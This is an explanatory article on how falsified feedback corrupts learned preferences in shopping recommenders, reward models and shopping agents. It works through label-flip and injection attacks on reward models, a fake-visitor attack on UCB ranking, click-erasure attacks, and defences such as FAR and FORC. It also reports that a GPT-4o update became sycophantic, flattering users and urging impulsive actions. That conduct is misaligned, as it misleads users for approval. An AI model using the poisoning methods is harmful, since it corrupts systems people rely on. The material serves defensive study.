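# How manipulated feedback on shopping platforms corrupts the preferences that AI systems learn

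## How shopping systems learn preferences, and where feedback can be falsified

In preference learning, a machine learning system estimates what people want from what they chose, rated or said. Online shops depend on it because a large store lists far more products than anyone could look through. Software uses feedback (clicks, purchases, ratings, reviews, votes and comparisons) to pick the few products a shopper sees first. Sellers gain from a high position, so some fake the feedback or pay for it. Feedback poisoning means deliberately adding or altering feedback so that the system learns a preference the manipulator wants. The poisoning rate is the share of all training feedback that the manipulator added or altered.

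Shoppers give explicit feedback when they leave a star rating, write a review or press a thumbs-up button. Clicks, searches and purchases are implicit feedback, which the platform treats as a sign of taste even though the shopper wasn't trying to express an opinion. Implicit feedback takes more interpretation, since people click on a listing partly because it is at the top of the page (position bias), and someone who buys a toy may have no interest in toys. Amazon uses both forms to personalise its store, drawing on a customer's purchase history, searches, saved lists, reviews and conversations with its shopping assistant.

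### The systems and their feedback

The recommender is the system that chooses and orders the items a user sees on the platform. In the usual design, described in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the platform records who clicked, liked or saved what, and collects the text and pictures of each item. Training turns each user and each item into a short list of numbers, which the recommender uses to predict which items will interest which users. A fake user is an account or visitor that acts to change the ranking, not to shop. Fake users add false entries to the platform's record, and the platform trains on the honest and false entries together.

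Wang and colleagues formulate the attacker's task as one optimisation nested inside another. The attacker proposes a batch of false interactions, trains a recommender on the real and false data combined, measures how far the target item has moved in the rankings, and revises the batch. Attackers rarely see a platform's model, but they can practise on a substitute. Typically a vendor wants its own product ranked higher or a rival's ranked lower, though a competing platform may want to make all the recommendations worse.

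A reward model learns from comparisons in which people see two options, often two chatbot answers, and mark the one they prefer. It learns to give the preferred option a higher score, and its scores are then used to train or steer another system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop for ChatGPT. The language model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the reward signals for its GPT-4o model. Further training of a language model on votes or comparisons of its answers is called preference tuning. Direct preference optimisation is a shorter method that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

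A shopping agent searches for products, compares them, and chooses or buys them for a person. In May 2026, Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping to replace its earlier assistant, Rufus. It can track a price and buy the item once the price falls to a target, and for some products it can complete the purchase at another retailer. According to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, conversations carry over between the shopping app, the website and Amazon's home devices, so a shopper can plan a science-fair volcano on a home device and ask the app for the supplies the next day. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Amazon's count, more than 400 million customers used the assistant in the year to October 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, added that few customers yet do much shopping through outside agents. Amazon shoppers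 are therefore most likely to use Amazon's own agent.

### Where a learned preference resides

A learned preference has to sit somewhere, and the place determines how many people it reaches and how anyone could remove it.

One place where feedback can be falsified is the platform's own data, which includes the ranking model that orders products for everybody and the user record that holds one person's history. Fake clicks that lift a product in the ranking model change the page for many shoppers, while a false entry in a user record changes it only for that user. Customers can inspect part of their record, and Amazon's About You page lets them correct or delete the details behind their recommendations, but they have no such page for the ranking model.

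Preferences can also be stored in a language model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A preference stored there affects everyone who uses the model and can't be removed by deleting a line of text. When OpenAI found that its April 2025 update had made GPT-4o too eager to please, it first changed the model's standing instructions and then restored the previous version, which took about a day.

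The last is agent memory, which consists of notes, preferences or past experiences that an agent stores and reads again in later sessions. Amazon's examples are that a shopper has sons aged five and eight who love sports, or prefers organic produce. The agent reads these notes before it answers, so they influence the answer without changing the model's weights. A false note about a favourite brand would work in the same way until somebody noticed and deleted it. In a product like Alexa for Shopping, user records and agent memory are hard to separate, because the assistant draws on past orders as well as on what the customer has told it.

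A seller can also sway an agent without altering any of these. Suppose an agent compares five kettles and picks the one with a "best seller" badge. The badge may have decided the sale, but if it is gone next week, the agent will compare the kettles afresh. This is one-off steering, which influences a single choice and leaves nothing behind in the system's weights, records or memory. A practical test is to remove the manipulated page and ask the agent again to see whether the effect persists. However, purchases are themselves feedback. If the agent buys the kettle and the platform adds the order to the customer's history, the steered choice becomes evidence for later recommendations, and the influence is no longer one-off.

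### From comparisons to scores

A comparison yields only a winner and a loser, while a ranking needs a score for every option. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, connects the two. It gives each option a score r and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

If A and B have equal scores, either is equally likely to be preferred, and the probability that A is preferred approaches 1 as its score rises further above B's. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Only the gap between scores matters, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons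 held back from training and by the behaviour of the system it trains.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. Suppose product A wins 60 of 100 honest comparisons with product B. If p is A's chance of winning a comparison, fitting maximises 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.6. The score gap is then ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in A's favour.

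With thousands of options, a reward model cannot learn each score separately, so it computes scores from features, such as the words of an answer or a product description. Training adjusts the model's weights step by step to raise the probability of the observed winners. Each comparison pushes the score gap toward the observed result, with a strength equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite result. At the fitted scores in the example, each win for A pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.4, and each win for B pushes it down with a strength of 0.6. The fit settles there because the pushes from A's 60 wins and B's 40 wins cancel out (60 × 0.4 = 40 × 0.6).

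Scores also let the model rank products that nobody has compared directly. If a third product, C, wins half of its comparisons with A, it receives the same score as A, and the model ranks it above B even though nobody has compared C with B. False feedback can affect rankings in the same way. If falsified comparisons push A below B, C also falls below B, even though none of those comparisons involved C.

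### Adding false labels and altering true ones

If a seller adds 30 fake wins for B, the tally becomes 60 to 70 and the score gap becomes ln(60/70), about −0.15, so the model ranks B first. Just 21 fake wins would be enough to reverse the order. If the seller can change existing labels, turning 11 of A's wins into losses would also reverse it, leaving a tally of 49 to 51.

| What the manipulator does | Wins for A | Wins for B | Score gap (A minus B) | Poisoning rate |
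|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 0.41 | 0% |
| Adds 21 wins for B | 60 | 61 | −0.02 | 17% |
| Adds 30 wins for B | 60 | 70 | −0.15 | 23% |
| Flips 11 of A's wins | 49 | 51 | −0.04 | 11% |
| Flips 14 of A's wins | 46 | 54 | −0.16 | 14% |

Flipping a label from A to B shifts the result more than adding a new win for B. An added win raises B's count by one, whereas a flip also lowers A's by one, so the margin moves by two. A flip also pulls harder on the fit. At the honest scores, a new win for B adds a downward pull of 0.6, while a flip adds that 0.6 and removes the upward pull of 0.4 from A's win, for a total change of 1.

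Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, build on a fact about direct preference optimisation in a simplified class of language models. Flipping a preference label shifts the training correction by an amount that doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. This amount grows with the difference between the two answers' features, and anyone holding the data can calculate it before training starts. One of their defences discards the comparisons whose reversal would have the largest effect, without trying to find out which ones were actually reversed, so it removes honest comparisons along with false ones. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives attackers a method that starts from one set of false labels and looks for another that produces the same reward model with fewer flips.

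*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes attacks that change the labels on existing pairs from attacks that inject new pairs. The attack that needs fewer labels does not necessarily cost less money, because the two require different access. A seller can use an open review form to add as many opinions as it has accounts, but it can't change anyone else's. To change labels, the manipulator has to get between honest people and the dataset. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists some ways to do this: malware that submits false comparisons from a user's device, attackers who sign up as paid annotators, and bribes to existing annotators. Bribing an annotator counts as changing a label because an honest annotator would have judged the same pair. The cost of each method limits how many labels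 the attacker can reach.

Training a language model on these scores amplifies the reversal. This training normally includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. Zhao shows that, ideally, the tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. Suppose A and B are now answers that recommend different products, both are equally likely at the start, and β is 0.1. The honest scores make A about 58 times as likely as B, but after the 30 fake wins, B is nearly 5 times as likely as A. Real training only approximates this result, but the probabilities still shift in the same direction, and a weaker penalty makes the shift larger.

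Direct preference optimisation aims at the same result without a separate reward model. It scores an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the starting model, and uses this score in the Bradley-Terry formula. False comparisons therefore affect the language model's weights directly.

### Why false preferences are hard to spot

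A vote for B over A can't be checked the way a photograph's label can, by looking at the animal in the picture. Tastes differ, and in the example 40 of the 100 honest comparisons went to B, so a false vote for B looks just like a sincere one. Wu and colleagues conclude that even screening by hand cannot reliably find the poisoned comparisons, since any of them may express an unusual but real taste. The tally of 49 to 51 after 11 flips isn't suspicious either, because an evenly divided public could produce the same result.

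Honest data are noisy too. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to check the labels in two public sets of human comparisons and reversed those the model disagreed with, which were 25% of one set and 20% of the other. Language models tuned on the revised labels improved more than models tuned on the originals, which suggests that many of the original labels were mistakes. With that many ordinary errors, flipping 11% of labels could easily go unnoticed.

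A 60 to 40 result gives a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.41 whether everyone leans slightly towards A or a majority strongly prefers A and a minority strongly prefers B. Zhao adds that labels also reflect fatigue, the wording of the instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values. The score combines all these influences into one number. Testing a reward model on held-back comparisons offers limited protection, because if they come from the same poisoned source, a model that has learned the false preference will score well on them.

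Defenders can look for fake users instead of judging each piece of feedback. Wang and colleagues describe filters that do this by examining users' behaviour, and attackers who make fake profiles resemble real ones. For language models, *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that detecting the poisoned data, the most common defence against other poisoning attacks, was ineffective against injected preference pairs. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model did weaken the attack.

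### When a learned preference is harmful

Manipulation does not always leave shoppers worse off. If fake wins raise the ranking of a kettle that buyers would have preferred anyway, the seller has cheated but the buyers have lost nothing. A learned preference is harmful when it makes the system favour options that serve users worse by their own standards. If a false note in an agent's memory leads it to buy a more expensive brand of batteries for someone who wants the cheapest, that person has been badly served, even if the batteries last longer. By the same test, a user who asks for sweets and gets them has not been badly served, even though sweets are unhealthy.

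Sincere feedback can also produce harmful preferences. OpenAI judged that votes from ordinary users had probably helped push an update of GPT-4o towards flattery, because people sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. The update also validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions, yet the small group who tried it before release seemed to like it. "The user's own standards" therefore has to mean more than what a person clicks on or applauds at the time, because otherwise no preference learned from honest clicks could be harmful. A better guide is what the person was trying to get, such as sound advice or a kettle that lasts, and would still endorse after finding out how the choice turned out.

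Harm to users is harder to measure than a change in rank. According to Wang and colleagues, the usual measures of an attack on a recommender are how much its accuracy falls and how far the targeted items move. If a product climbs fifty places after fake clicks are injected, that is good evidence that the recommender learned something false. Showing harm also requires comparing what users got with what they would have got without the fake clicks.

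## Fake clicks that mislead a product ranking

Sellers can pay click farms, which use hired people or bots to click on a listing so that the product looks popular to the platform. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2023) studies how this affects a ranking that the platform keeps revising as clicks arrive, and proposes two ways to limit the damage. In the paper's model, the manipulator controls only some of the visitors. The fake clicks distort the platform's estimates of how appealing each product is, and the distortion remains after the fake visitors have gone.

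### A shop where people look from the top down

In the model, a platform ranks n products for T visitors, who arrive one at a time. A real shopper looks at the top product and clicks on it with a fixed probability that depends only on the product. A click ends the search. A shopper who doesn't click leaves or moves down to the next product and repeats the process. Researchers call this a cascade model. The best ranking orders products from highest to lowest click probability, but the platform has to estimate those probabilities from clicks, and it learns nothing from a visitor about products that visitor never reached (an extreme form of position bias).

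Of the T visitors, F are fake, and the platform can't tell which. One manipulator controls all the fake visitors. It can study everything that has happened so far, choose when to send the next fake visitor, and have that visitor click on any product or none. Withholding clicks can do more harm than making them. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from online advertising, in which a bot repeatedly runs searches that bring up a rival's advertisement and doesn't click on it, to make its click rate look poor.

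Regret measures the damage. It is the number of clicks real shoppers would have made if the platform had always used the best ranking, minus the number they actually made. Fake clicks don't count toward either number. Some regret is unavoidable, because the platform has to show poor products occasionally to find out that they are poor. Under a good learning method, regret grows like log T, where T is the number of visitors, so the loss per visitor shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to T, the platform keeps losing the same share of clicks.

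### Upper-confidence-bound learning

Upper-confidence-bound learning (UCB) is a standard way to balance showing what already looks good against trying what is still uncertain. For each product the platform takes the click rate so far, adds a margin for uncertainty, and ranks the products by the total. A common form is

score = clicks / views + √(2 ln T / views).

A product with few views has a wide margin, which raises its score and moves it near the top. As views accumulate, the margin narrows and the score approaches the true click rate.

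Upper confidence bound (UCB) ranking recovers easily from overestimates of a product's click rate, but underestimates are much harder to correct. If fake clicks make a poor product look good, the platform puts it at the top, real shoppers pass it over, and its estimated click rate falls. If a good product looks bad, it ranks too low for shoppers to see, so the platform doesn't get the views it needs to correct the estimate.

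### The two-product attack

Golrezaei and colleagues base their attack on this asymmetry. Every real shopper who looks at product A clicks on it, while only half of those who look at B click on it. Real shoppers look only at the top position. The fake visitors come first, in two waves of 2(ln T)² each. The first wave clicks on nothing. The second clicks on B whenever it is at the top and never clicks on A. All later visitors are real.

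With T at one million, (ln T)² is about 190, and each wave has about 382 visitors. The formula above then gives roughly these scores:

| Stage | A: clicks / views | A's score | B: clicks / views | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 382 fake visitors who click on nothing | 0 / 191 | 0.38 | 0 / 191 | 0.38 |
| After 382 more who click only on B | 0 / 191 | 0.38 | 382 / 573 | 0.89 |
| After 100,000 real shoppers | 0 / 191 | 0.38 | 50,400 / 100,600 | 0.52 |

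B's score falls towards its true click rate of 0.5, which is still above A's score of 0.38. The platform therefore never shows A at the top again, and no real shopper ever looks at it. Half of all later visitors leave without the click they would have given A, a loss of about 500,000 clicks. The 764 fake visitors who caused this are less than 0.1% of the total.

The general theorem is that fake visitors numbering on the order of (log T)² can make UCB's regret grow in proportion to T. The logarithm is squared so that A's margin shrinks as T grows. After (ln T)² views, the margin is √(2 / ln T), so A's score eventually falls below B's click rate whatever constant the platform uses in its formula. At a given T, though, the constant matters. If the platform in the example doubled its margins, A's score would be 0.76, the platform would try A again within a few thousand real visitors, and the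 attack would fail. "On the order of" also leaves out constant factors, such as the factor of four between 190 and 764.

The example also makes the manipulator's job easier because all of the shop's first visitors are fake. If a single real shopper had seen A early on, they would have clicked on it. The attack is therefore most plausible for newly listed products with little traffic.

### Wider margins when the number of fakes is known

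Platforms may be able to estimate from past data how many visitors are fake, even if they can't identify them. Golrezaei and colleagues' Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR) uses such an estimate, F. It widens the margin of error on each product's click rate by F divided by the product's views, which is the most that F fake visitors could shift that rate. FAR records that product A is better than product B only when the lowest plausible click rate for A exceeds the highest plausible rate for B. These comparisons form a graph, and the platform ranks products in an order consistent with it. When the graph allows more than one order, FAR puts the product with the fewest views first. An earlier method, TopRank, orders such products at random, so it gathers evidence about rarely viewed products more slowly.

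In the two-product attack, FAR would have shown each product 382 times by the time the fake visitors ran out. F / views would then be 2, which is larger than any possible click rate, so FAR would draw no conclusion and keep showing both. Real shoppers would soon supply the missing clicks on A.

For a fixed set of products with clear gaps between their click rates, FAR's expected regret is of order log T + F. Using the explicit constants from the proof and the example's numbers, FAR is almost certain to rank the products correctly once each has about 12,200 views, and its expected loss is at most about 6,900 clicks. That bound is still nine lost clicks per fake visitor, but UCB loses about 500,000 clicks in total.

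### Parallel learners when it is unknown

If the platform doesn't know F, it can't set the extra margin. Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC) runs about log₂ T copies of the learner, or 20 for a million visitors, and sends each visitor to one copy at random. Copy 2 gets a quarter of the visitors, copy 3 an eighth, and so on, while copy 1 gets the remaining half or so. In the example, copy 10 would get about one visitor in 1,024, which on average means less than one of the 764 fakes. Copy 10 therefore needs only a small, fixed allowance for fake visitors, which can be set without knowing how many there are in total.

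But copy 10 also gets fewer than 1,000 of the million visitors, so alone it would learn very slowly. FORC compensates by passing information between copies in both directions. When a sparsely sampled copy finds that A beats B, FORC adds that result to all the busier copies. If a busy copy had already found the opposite, its graph now contains a loop, and FORC discards that copy and any busier ones. FORC also gives the sparsely sampled copies the busier copies' click data, heavily down-weighted, which speeds up their learning and lets in only a few extra fake clicks.

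FORC's regret is of order F log T, or (log T)² when F is smaller than log T. The formulas for both methods come from the earlier version of the work because the abstract of the 2023 journal version mentions worst-case guarantees without stating them. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2021 conference version and restates FORC's bound in the same form.

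These orders of growth are reassuring only when T is very large. Putting the example's numbers into the last line of the FORC proof gives a limit of about 78 million lost clicks, but the example has only a million visitors. The limit falls below UCB's loss once T reaches several hundred million. For shops of ordinary size, the case for FORC therefore depends on simulations.

Golrezaei and colleagues simulated ten products and two million visitors who looked at the top four positions. Real click rates ranged from 2% to 30%. About 20,000 visitors (1%) were fake, and they came early, with each arrival having a 75% chance of being fake until all the fake visitors had appeared. They tried to move the sixth- and seventh-best products into the top four, first by not clicking on rival products and then by clicking on the two they were promoting.

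Over 100 runs, the cascade version of UCB quickly settled on a ranking with the promoted products in the top four, and its regret kept growing at a steady rate. The two defences, FAR and FORC, did worse than UCB at first because they were still exploring, but they eventually reached the right ranking. FORC lost fewer clicks than FAR, even though FAR had been given the number of fake clicks. In a typical run, FORC's busiest copy had placed the promoted products at the top by visitor 50,000. By visitor 150,000, a copy that handled one visitor in 16 had detected the error, and FORC had discarded the busiest copy.

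The tests gave both defences smaller safety margins than the proofs require (FAR allowed for only half the fakes), so they show how well a less cautious version of each method works. The test conditions were also difficult for UCB. Golrezaei and colleagues point out that all three methods would do better if fake visitors only ever clicked, or if they arrived later.

### Attacks that alter real shoppers' clicks

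*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that changes real shoppers' clicks, the equivalent of flipping labels, instead of sending fake visitors. The attacker sees the displayed list and the shopper's real click, then decides what the platform will record.

One attack on the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm keeps a running tally for every product except the target. When a shopper clicks on a rival product, the attacker erases the click if needed to keep the rival's recorded click rate a set distance below a cautious estimate of the target's. UCB then rarely shows the rivals. With a distance of 0.1 and a million visitors, it shows each rival at most about 4,100 times and the target the rest of the time. The number of altered clicks grows only logarithmically with the number of visitors.

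Attacking a ranked list takes more care, because the record must still be believable after a click is erased. In the cascade model, a shopper who didn't click would have read on, so the attacker moves the click to a lower product that it wants to favour, if the list has one. Zuo and colleagues also tested an attack on a ranking model in which shoppers may click on several items, using artificial data and MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The attack promoted the target about as well as a crude one that erased every click outside a favoured group, but it altered 50% fewer clicks on the artificial data and 40% fewer on MovieLens.

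Fake clicks may keep a product at the top of a ranking even after the attacker stops. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023), the attacker records a click on the target product every time it appears and no clicks on anything else, then quits. One method attacked this way is BatchRank, which permanently separates better products from worse ones once the evidence seems sufficient. The attack has to last for 16 L ln T visitors, where L is the number of products and T is the total number of visitors. For 50 products and a million visitors, that is about the first 11,000. BatchRank then keeps the target at the top for all later visitors.

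### Newer defences and the cost of an early attack

Xie and colleagues tested how much the timing of an attack matters. They simulated 500 products, a five-product list and a million visitors, and let an attacker corrupt the feedback from 100,000 of the visitors. The attack either came in ten bursts spread over the whole period or hit the first 100,000 visitors. The table gives the clicks lost by their two robust methods and by two ordinary UCB methods.

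| Learning method | Attack in ten bursts | Attack all at the start |
|---|---|---|
| CascadeRKC (knows the amount of corruption) | 2,499 | 68,876 |
| CascadeRAC (doesn't know it) | 4,930 | 72,468 |
| CascadeUCB | 23,290 | 134,457 |
| CascadeKL-UCB | 29,371 | 97,822 |

An early attack hurt the robust methods 15 to 28 times as much as a spread-out one. They still did better than ordinary UCB, but their advantage shrank from roughly fivefold or more to less than twofold. The spread-out bursts do so little partly because both robust methods drop a product for good once they have enough evidence against it, so later false clicks can't bring it back.

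Ghaffari and colleagues criticise FORC and CascadeRAC because the regret of both methods includes the amount of corruption multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Ghaffari and colleagues' method, M²UCB-V, has regret of order KC + K log T / Δ, where K is the number of products, C is the number of corrupted rounds and Δ is the smallest gap in click probability between a product that belongs on the list and one that doesn't. M²UCB-V sorts each product's views into random groups and records whether most views in each group led to a click, because a few false clicks rarely change the majority. It then calculates the click rate that would produce the observed share of groups in which most views led to a click.

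In tests on restaurants, films and musicians with 40,000 visitors, corruption affected up to 25% of rounds, all at the start. M²UCB-V lost the fewest clicks for restaurants and films at every corruption level from 5% upwards. CascadeRAC did slightly better for musicians at 20% and above, but it performed worst when there was no corruption because it always guards against it.

The click probabilities in these tests came from star ratings, and the method may work less well with real click rates. If shoppers click on a product 5% of the time, only about three in 100,000 groups of nine views will have a majority of clicks. The platform would need a great many views to tell that product from one clicked 4% of the time.

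The guarantees themselves are also open to doubt. In FORC's model, the manipulator decides whether the next visitor is fake before the platform picks a copy and a ranking. Zuo and colleagues' attacker acts afterwards and needs to alter clicks only when the platform shows a product it wants to suppress. Suppose it cuts A's recorded click rate from 0.6 to 0.2 and leaves B's at 0.4. The platform's data are then identical to honest data from a shop where B is better. A learner that explores little in an honest shop will soon stop showing A, after which the attacker has almost nothing left to alter. FORC's guarantee doesn't cover this attacker. The models of Xie and colleagues and of Ghaffari and colleagues let the manipulator see the list first, and they count only changes to displayed products as corruption. Their guarantees for an unknown amount of corruption are therefore hard to reconcile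 with an attack that needs so few altered clicks. FAR avoids the problem if its figure for F covers every altered click, because it keeps exploring until that many false clicks could no longer have changed the order.

### Click farms in practice, and what the theory omits

The public evidence that sellers pay to raise their products in real rankings is mostly journalism. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues link their click attack to click farms and cite a 2018 *Wall Street Journal* article on how sellers trick Amazon to increase sales and a 2019 BuzzFeed article on sellers who paid $10,000 a month to reach the top. Sellers who pay that much probably expect a return, but the payments don't show how many clicks they get or how far their products climb. None of the experiments above measured a live shop.

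Real platforms also have defences that the models leave out. They can check accounts, payment details and devices, and several hundred visitors in a row who click on nothing would stand out in any traffic log. Golrezaei and colleagues assume that fake visitors are indistinguishable from real ones, so F is best read as the number of fake visitors who get past such checks. Golrezaei argues on MIT Sloan's website that robust learning is easy to add, because platforms already have the data and don't need to know how much of it is fraudulent.

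The manipulator's expenses are also missing, since every fake visitor uses one unit of F whether it clicks, browses or buys. If the platform ranks by sales, a seller has to place fake orders. *To Brush or Not to Brush* (Jin, Yang and Hosanagar, 2022) examines this practice, known as brushing. For a $30 kettle, 764 fake orders would tie up about $23,000. The seller would get most of that back, minus the platform's commission and the cost of sending parcels, whereas 764 fake clicks require no purchase.

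## Sponsored placement as training data

A seller can also get clicks legally, by advertising on the platform. Sellers pay for the position of a sponsored result, while the platform's ranking places organic results without payment. Real shoppers click on the sponsored listing and some buy, so the poisoning rate is zero. But if the platform trains its organic ranking on those clicks and ignores the payment behind them, it treats clicks that came from a paid position as evidence of popularity. The product may then keep a high rank after its seller stops advertising.

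### From payment to organic rank

On Amazon, sellers bid on search terms and pay for each click. Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, recorded the results of more than 1.4 million searches between May and July 2022. A typical page had 60 positions, of which 12 were sponsored, often including the first four. After allowing for each product's popularity that week and its sales on the previous three days, Yu estimated that moving up one place increased sales by 0.36% in general and by about 1.7% for products near the top. A sudden rise in demand could still have lifted a product's sales and its rank on the same day, so the true effects may be smaller.

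The step from sales to organic rank is less well documented. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (Dash, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) relies on a 2016 paper by Sorokina and Cantú-Paz about Amazon's search engine. It says the organic ranking for a search term draws on earlier shoppers' clicks, product-page visits and purchases. This leaves open whether a click on a sponsored listing counts as much as a click on an organic one, or at all. The paper also cites a 2023 lawsuit in which the US Federal Trade Commission says shoppers in Amazon's internal experiments were 46 times more likely to click on advertised products than on others. If even a small part of those clicks reaches the ranking model, the effect on organic rank could be large.

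People who advise sellers are more definite and commonly say that advertising lifts a product's organic rank, but they can't see the ranking code. Researchers sometimes repeat their claims as fact. For example, Dash and colleagues credit Amazon with the statistic that 35% of shoppers click on the first result, but they cite a marketing guide called "Cracking Amazon's A9 Algorithm". Yu mentions that sellers might advertise to improve their future organic rank but leaves this possibility out of the model. *Learning to Advertise for Organic Traffic Maximization in E-Commerce Product Feeds* (2019) starts from the link between advertising and organic rank and studies how to use advertising to bring in unpaid traffic.

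Some platforms keep advertising separate from organic ranking. According to Jerath, Abhishek and Sharma in *The Impact of “Retail Media” on Online Marketplaces*, the Indian marketplace Flipkart doesn't use what it learns from selling an advertising slot to set organic rankings, and managers at other marketplaces described a similar separation. *One Model, Two Markets* (2026) builds the separation into a single recommender, in which bids raise only the scores of sponsored items. In a test on data from the game shop Steam, the organic top ten included 18.5% of the relevant items when bids counted heavily and 18.6% when they didn't count. Both arrangements keep bids out of the organic ranking, but clicks on the paid positions can still influence it when the system is retrained.

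A recommender can learn from exposure imposed on it. Zhang (2026) reports a field experiment in which a short-video platform showed users "sleep reminder" content to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the experiment. Zhang attributes this to the campaign revealing a demand for the promoted content that ordinary use had not, which the recommender then updated to meet. What the recommender learned about people's viewing preferences was accurate.

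### Dividing clicks by exposure

Suppose 1,000 shoppers search for a kettle. Product A is sponsored and appears at the top, where 900 shoppers see it and 10% of them click. Product B appears further down, where 300 see it and 12% click. A gets 90 clicks and B gets 36, so a ranking based on raw counts puts A first. Dividing each product's clicks by the number of shoppers who saw it puts B first.

Inverse propensity weighting counts each click as 1 divided by the propensity, which is the probability that a shopper sees the product.

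| Product | Saw it | Clicks | Propensity | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sponsored) | 900 | 90 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 100 |
| B (organic) | 300 | 36 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 120 |

The weighted totals estimate how many clicks each product would have received if all 1,000 shoppers had seen it. In general,

estimated click rate = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / pᵢ),

where N is the number of shoppers, cᵢ is 1 if shopper i clicked and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability that shopper i saw the product. A shopper who would click with probability r on seeing the product contributes p × r / p on average, which is r, so the exposure cancels out. This holds only if the propensities reflect who sees what. If the platform shows A mainly to people who already like its brand, a flat propensity of 0.9 will overrate it.

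In training, the weight multiplies each click's effect on the model, so a platform can add the correction without redesigning its ranking system. *MELODI* (2026), a recent lightweight ranking method, was trained without this correction on a purchase log that reflects the exposure and position biases of the system that collected it. The paper describes inverse propensity weighting as a possible addition and acknowledges that the bias limits what can be concluded from its industrial results.

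### Where the correction breaks down

Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 shoppers see B. On average 1.2 of them click, and each click counts as 100. There is a 28% chance that nobody clicks, in which case B's estimated click rate is zero. One click makes the estimate equal to A's rate, and two clicks make it twice A's rate. Even with the original 300 views, chance alone typically moves B's measured rate by about 1.9 percentage points, nearly the whole gap between the products. If nobody sees B, its click rate can't be estimated this way because there are no clicks to weight.

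Large weights also reduce the number of fake clicks needed to inflate a product's total. If B had 10 views, a fake click on it would count as 100 clicks, while a fake click on A would count as about 1.1. The platform can cap the weights, but a cap of 20 would reduce B's expected total from 120 to 24 and leave B underrated again.

Mistaken propensities can also reverse the order. If the platform believes that only 600 shoppers saw A, it corrects the 90 clicks to 150 and A returns to the top. Any estimate below 750 would have the same effect. Advertising makes such mistakes likely, because the platform knows what it displayed but not what shoppers considered. *Do Sellers Benefit from Sponsored Product Listings?*, a large study on a shopping app, found that near the top of the page, but not lower down, shoppers preferred an organic listing to a sponsored listing of the same product in the same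 position. Suppose a third of the 900 shoppers skipped A because of its label. Then 600 considered it and 15% of those clicked, which would make A the better product after all.

Labelling a listing as an advertisement can attract people or put them off. Yu cites one study in which the label raised calls to a restaurant by 77%, and another in which more prominent labels drove shoppers to other listings. AI agents may react differently from people. A propensity estimated from organic listings can therefore be too high or too low for sponsored ones.

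An advertisement's click rate also depends on the products shown around it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) distinguishes overexposure, where some items appear more often than others, from competition, where some items tend to appear beside popular or unpopular alternatives. If A's advertisement usually appears beside poor kettles, its click rate will be high even when the platform has counted the views correctly. Models that estimate an item's appeal relative to the others on the page can reduce both problems.

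Sometimes the platform has the information it needs and doesn't use it. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, show in simulations that splitting a recommender into separate modules can keep recorded data from reaching the module that needs it. This would happen with payment if the advertising system stored the record and the organic ranking never received it. Sharing the record would help, but a more reliable way to learn propensities is to show products in random positions to a small share of visitors, because the platform then sets the probabilities itself. Random ordering makes the page worse for those visitors but also gives rarely seen products some views.

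### What sponsored results look like on Amazon

How much a paid position distorts a ranking depends partly on which product is placed there. Dash and colleagues simulated 4,800 searches on Amazon's sites in the United States, India, Germany and France. They searched for 1,000 terms once on each site with the default settings. To see further down the organic list, they also searched for 50 popular terms four times on each site within a product category. The searches returned about 2.4 million organic and 638,000 sponsored results. Dash and colleagues reported a sponsored share of nearly 30%, but they calculated their percentages by dividing sponsored results by organic ones. Sponsored results made up about 21% of all results, close to the 12 positions in 60 that Yu observed.

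In 87% of the default searches, at least one advertisement came before the first organic result. Dash and colleagues compared these top advertisements with an equal number of top organic results. The table gives their figures for the 50 popular terms.

| | US | India | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sponsored products missing from the first three pages of organic results | 65% | 44% | 48% | 53% |
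| Searches where top sponsored results cost more on average | 71% | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| Searches where they cost at least 1.5 times as much | 45% | 42% | 57% | 36% |
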